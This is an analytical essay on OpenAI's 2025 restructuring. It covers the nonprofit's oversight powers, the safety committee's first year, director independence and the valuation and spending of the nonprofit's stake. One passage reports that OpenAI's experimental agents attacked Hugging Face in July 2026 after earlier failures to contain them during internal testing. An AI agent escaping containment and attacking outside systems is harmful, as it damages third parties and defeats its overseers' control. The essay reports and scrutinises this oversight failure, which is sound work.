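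The agreements require annual training in the directors' separate duties, and a majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. In May 2025 Chan Loui wanted a stricter definition of independence than owning no equity in OpenAI. The new definition is stricter as written, because it excludes managers, employees and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board decides which relationships disqualify someone.

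Critics doubt that it decides strictly enough. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, points out that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Another director, Adam D'Angelo, holds equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. These ties are the kind of interest that Chan Loui said an equity test would miss, though they don't prove that either director put the company ahead of the mission.

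The nonprofit also lost its separate authority over AGI. OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first. But Not For Private Gain noted that Microsoft's broader intellectual property rights no longer exclude AGI. The nonprofit can still influence how OpenAI uses AGI, through the safety committee and its choice of directors, but it can't claim the technology for itself. Chan Loui expected this in May, when she said that whatever the new corporation developed would probably belong to all its shareholders.

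### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the nonprofit has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions without anyone pushing back. Not For Private Gain (2026), whose follow-up report quotes the testimony, called this encouraging. The testimony also supports Chan Loui's first view, because no grant could have bought the power to delay OpenAI's models. But OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. If the delays were short, they may have hurt the company very little.

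The committee also has no visible staff. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to run its grants. The committee's members were part-time directors, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the contract for this is not public, so the committee may be getting help that outsiders can't see.

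Taylor's testimony in the same trial made the campaigners more worried. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group did the research and "ensures safety". His answer is close to the opposite of Chan Loui's view that the nonprofit mattered because of its place inside the company, though the question was narrow and the nonprofit was never supposed to run its own safety laboratory under the new structure.

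The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents would have been a good test of the committee, but the committee's role before the attack is unknown. In late June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures to contain the agents. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

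The incident also happened during internal testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee's remit covers development, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board document that set out the committee's exact powers. As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, to include the committee's power to stop a release.

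Part-time directors depend heavily on the company's own safety staff, and it is disputed whether one of OpenAI's safety teams still exists. The *OpenAI Report Card* states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, shortly before the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. He also joined the safety committee. Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten people. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement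 "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards, and suggested that the appointment looked like public relations.

Christiano was an odd choice for that purpose. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he joined because he saw a substantial risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future, and thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He believed OpenAI could lower the risk considerably if it rose to the challenge. He has the relevant expertise that the campaigners had asked for in a new director. He and Kolter can't outvote the other nine, but they can question the company's safety decisions without also answering to its shareholders.

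OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Counting from the restructuring, the first was due by late October 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had intervened, what staff it had, and whether its contractual rights and the nonprofit's Class N powers would survive a stock market listing.

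## What the nonprofit's stake was worth and when it could be spent

Chan Loui told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that the most complicated part of OpenAI's plan was how to compensate the nonprofit fairly. She left the amount to the investment bankers but listed three things they would have to value: the nonprofit's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, its claim on profits above the investors' caps, and its control of the company.

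The nearest precedent, the conversion of many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers into for-profit companies in the 1990s, was discouraging. States made them set up foundations in exchange. Some of those foundations are now very large, but Chan Loui's colleague Horwitz, an expert on these deals, cautioned that a couple of them should have received a lot more.

### Intellectual property, profits and control

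Chan Loui had heard figures of about $37 billion and about $80 billion for the whole package. She understood the lower figure as payment for the intellectual property. The higher figure was roughly half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation.

Neither figure seems to come from adding up the parts. Wiblin gave the low one as $37.5 billion, which someone may have reached by starting with a 25% share. If the $157 billion included the $6.6 billion that OpenAI had just raised, the company was worth about $150 billion before the new money, and a quarter of that is $37.5 billion.

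The profits were the hardest part to value, because the nonprofit would be paid last. In Chan Loui's example, a $10 billion investment by Microsoft with a 100-fold cap would entitle it to $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything, not counting Microsoft's later investments or those of other investors. But OpenAI had not fully disclosed its caps, and Microsoft's was probably lower. With a tenfold cap, the same investment would entitle Microsoft to $100 billion. Wiblin had heard estimates from $200 billion to $1 trillion for the total that would have to be paid out before the nonprofit received a share.

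Chan Loui wasn't sure whether a claim that ranked behind so many others was worth anything. Wiblin argued that it could be worth more than all the others. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, he said, the nonprofit would get nothing. But if OpenAI had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion. If investors take the first $1 trillion, the exact figure is $990 billion, which is 1% of the remaining $99 trillion.

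This works because whoever collects last has nothing more to lose once profits fall below the threshold, but keeps every extra dollar above it. A wider spread of possible outcomes makes the claim more valuable, even if the average stays the same. Stock options gain value from uncertainty for the same reason. The weakness of Wiblin's example is that its answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of $100 trillion is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the claim is worth about $10 billion.

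The nonprofit's stake would also carry a control premium, the extra amount buyers pay for a stake that lets them direct a company. Wiblin put the usual premium at 20% to 40% and thought OpenAI's should be much higher. Chan Loui had also heard 40%. A 40% premium would raise the low figure to about $52 billion and the high one to $112 billion. She understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed it should receive a premium, which she found encouraging.

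Wiblin suggested pricing control by imagining an auction in which Google, Microsoft and the world's governments could all bid. Chan Loui found this interesting but said Microsoft would not like it. She also wondered whether anyone would have a controlling interest once the nonprofit left. If ownership were spread among many investors, none would be buying control, so none would have much reason to pay extra for it. Wiblin's second test avoids this problem because the nonprofit would refuse any price that didn't make up for what its mission would lose, whatever the market would pay.

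### A negotiation with the same people on both sides

Chan Loui said the nonprofit and the business had to negotiate at arm's length, as if they were independent parties, to find a fair market value. But Altman ran the business, sat on the nonprofit's board, and now expected equity. She thought he could present his case to the other directors but had to stay out of their discussion and vote. Wiblin thought Altman was too conflicted even to propose the deal.

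OpenAI's employees had a similar conflict, since they could keep any money that didn't go to the nonprofit. Chan Loui said people should therefore have been less impressed by the employees' support for Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit's original employees had moved to the business, so only the directors without a financial interest in OpenAI were left to defend the charity.

Those directors needed their own advisers. Chan Loui knew the nonprofit had good lawyers of its own but didn't know whether it had its own valuers. She and Wiblin thought Goldman Sachs was advising OpenAI as a whole in its talks with Microsoft. A bank in that position would have little reason to argue for a larger payment to the nonprofit.

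OpenAI later said that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the final terms unanimously. This addresses part of Chan Loui's concern, though OpenAI didn't name the advisers or explain whether Altman voted. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the board negotiated hard, because nearly all the directors would also sit on the new company's board. The attorneys general gave the nonprofit some outside protection, and Delaware at least had its own bankers review the deal.

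### From $37 billion to $130 billion

By February 2025 Chan Loui was still seeing reports that the nonprofit would get $30 billion to $40 billion. On 10 February Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for its stake and said the nonprofit could return to its original purpose. Altman rejected the offer on Twitter almost at once. Soon afterwards, in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* with Wiblin, Chan Loui called his reply a slip because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board.

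She thought Musk's bid set "kind of a floor" for the valuation. The directors could turn it down if they doubted that he had the money or thought the sale would harm the mission, but they would have to explain why a much lower price was fair. She said most people saw the bid as a tactic to stop OpenAI from buying out the nonprofit cheaply. She also suspected that even Musk's price was too low, since SoftBank was discussing an investment that valued OpenAI at $260 billion.

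OpenAI's own figure rose above Musk's that autumn. In September its chair, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The recapitalization in October gave it 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Musk's bid may have helped, but the company's value had also roughly doubled since February. The shares show the effect of that growth:

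| Figure | Amount | Value of OpenAI at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low figure, November 2024 | $37.5 billion | $157 billion | 24% |
| High figure, November 2024 | $80 billion | $157 billion | 51% |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion | $260 billion | 37% |
| Final stake, October 2025 | $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% |

The nonprofit received a stake worth more than three times the low figure and a third more than Musk had offered. But the stake was 26% of the company, only slightly more than the share implied by the low figure, and would have been worth about $41 billion at the November 2024 valuation.

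The nonprofit still did better than the difference between 24% and 26% suggests. New investors had bought in since 2024, which would have diluted a stake agreed then. More importantly, the 2024 figures were compensation for giving up control. Under the deal that gave it 26%, the nonprofit kept formal control, though in a weaker form, and also received a warrant.

### Whether 26% was a fair exchange

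Taylor defended the deal by saying that the nonprofit was now one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever, had a route to large resources before AGI arrived, and would grow richer as the company did.

Critics focused on what the nonprofit had given up. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that it had previously held valuable control rights and "the bulk of the profit interests" in a company worth well over $500 billion, if you counted the nonprofit's own interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also points to the nonprofit's lost claim on profits above the caps.

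Whether the nonprofit was underpaid depends largely on how much investors and employees could have collected before they reached their caps. The estimates Wiblin had heard give very different answers. Suppose the most they could have collected was $1 trillion. If OpenAI's lifetime profits were worth $1.35 trillion in today's money, the nonprofit would have received $350 billion under the old terms, about the same as its 26% under the new ones. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI makes less than $1.35 trillion and worse if it makes more.

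If the threshold was only $200 billion, the break-even point would fall to about $270 billion. Investors already valued OpenAI at nearly twice that in October 2025, so the new terms would look very bad for the nonprofit. OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing the old caps.

Even with the higher threshold, the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received in the extreme outcomes that Wiblin thought made its claim valuable. If OpenAI made $100 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit $99 trillion. A 26% stake would give it $26 trillion, and less once OpenAI issued more shares. In return, the nonprofit's stake would be worth a substantial amount if OpenAI were merely a very successful company. A charity could reasonably want that, but it doesn't show that 26% was the right share.

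### The warrant

The warrant may restore some of the lost upside by giving the nonprofit the right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in late 2040. With a starting valuation of $500 billion, that implies a company worth at least $5 trillion. The further the price is above the target on that date, the more shares the nonprofit gets. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but hasn't said how large it could be, and thezvi complained about the missing details.

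According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI's shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are probably the warrant, which would make it roughly a sixth of the total. Together, the equity and the rights come to around 31% of the company's implied value, clearly above the low figure from 2024 but far below the high one.

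OpenAI's description of the warrant ties the payment to the share price at expiry. Reaching the tenfold target in 2030 would earn the nonprofit nothing extra, and a disaster in 2035 could make the warrant worthless. The objection that the warrant rewards speed would be serious if the warrant paid out as soon as the share price had risen tenfold, because the nonprofit is supposed to stop OpenAI from releasing dangerous models and shouldn't earn a bonus for getting rich quickly.

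The warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to want OpenAI to become enormous, and its directors may believe that a cautious company would lose to its competitors. But the 26% stake creates the same temptation on a larger scale, as did the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps.

### Rich in shares

Wiblin's main worry was that the nonprofit might not be able to spend its payment soon enough, a problem he said almost nobody was discussing. Private companies often restrict when shareholders can sell. If the nonprofit received only shares, it might have to wait ten years to sell them, and by then AGI might exist. He thought the crucial time to fund work on AI safety and governance was now, and that accepting only shares would be almost negligent.

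Chan Loui agreed, and compared it to "getting a bequest" and waiting for the other person to die. She hoped for a mixture of cash and shares, or a requirement that the business pay the nonprofit some cash each year. Wiblin proposed giving the nonprofit the right to sell about 10% of its shares each year, which he thought was as much as it could sensibly spend. After Musk's bid, Chan Loui again told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit needed enough liquid resources to operate.

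OpenAI's accounts of the final deal describe shares and a warrant but no cash payment. EconoTimes reported that the nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025. That is 0.03% of the value of its equity at the end of that year, whereas Wiblin's 10% would have been $14 billion. The comparison is harsh because the recapitalization closed only two months before the year ended. In December, the nonprofit awarded $40.5 million of the total to 208 community organisations.

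In October 2025 the nonprofit committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the nonprofit hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money.

Taylor gave a partial answer in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026, writing that the nonprofit expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Fortune (2026) called the pledge a major development in OpenAI's philanthropy, but $1 billion was less than 1% of what the nonprofit owned. At $1 billion a year, the nonprofit would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

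The community grants are the easiest to follow. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records a further $9.5 million, which completed the first $50 million fund. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million in October for 163 nonprofits. These total $59.5 million in 2026, about 6% of the promised $1 billion. The other programmes have probably added to this, but the nonprofit doesn't seem to have published a total for the grants it approved or paid during the year.

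The community grants also fund different work from what Wiblin thought urgent. They go to local support services, arts groups and news organisations exploring how AI could help them. This is consistent with Wiblin's prediction that a foundation under this much scrutiny might avoid speculative grants that could make it look bad.

The AI resilience programme is closer to what he had in mind. It is meant to support independent testing of AI models, basic safety research, and work on biological threats and AI's effects on children. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, heads the programme. He knows the technology well, but Chan Loui had warned in February 2025 that a foundation under the company's supervision could end up serving its marketing. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the health programme, came from outside OpenAI. He had overseen more than $500 million in grants at the funder Coefficient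 Giving.

A lack of cash may not be the only reason for the slow start. The nonprofit had almost no staff when it received its shares, and Wiblin said nobody could usefully hand out $10 billion at once. Still, the record so far supports his warning more than Taylor's talk of major resources before AGI.

OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing, which could let the nonprofit sell shares sooner than Wiblin feared. The value of its stake has probably grown. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth roughly $190 billion, assuming that the $122 billion of new investment diluted the nonprofit as much as other shareholders. But selling shares to pay for grants would leave the nonprofit with fewer votes to protect OpenAI Group's directors from removal.
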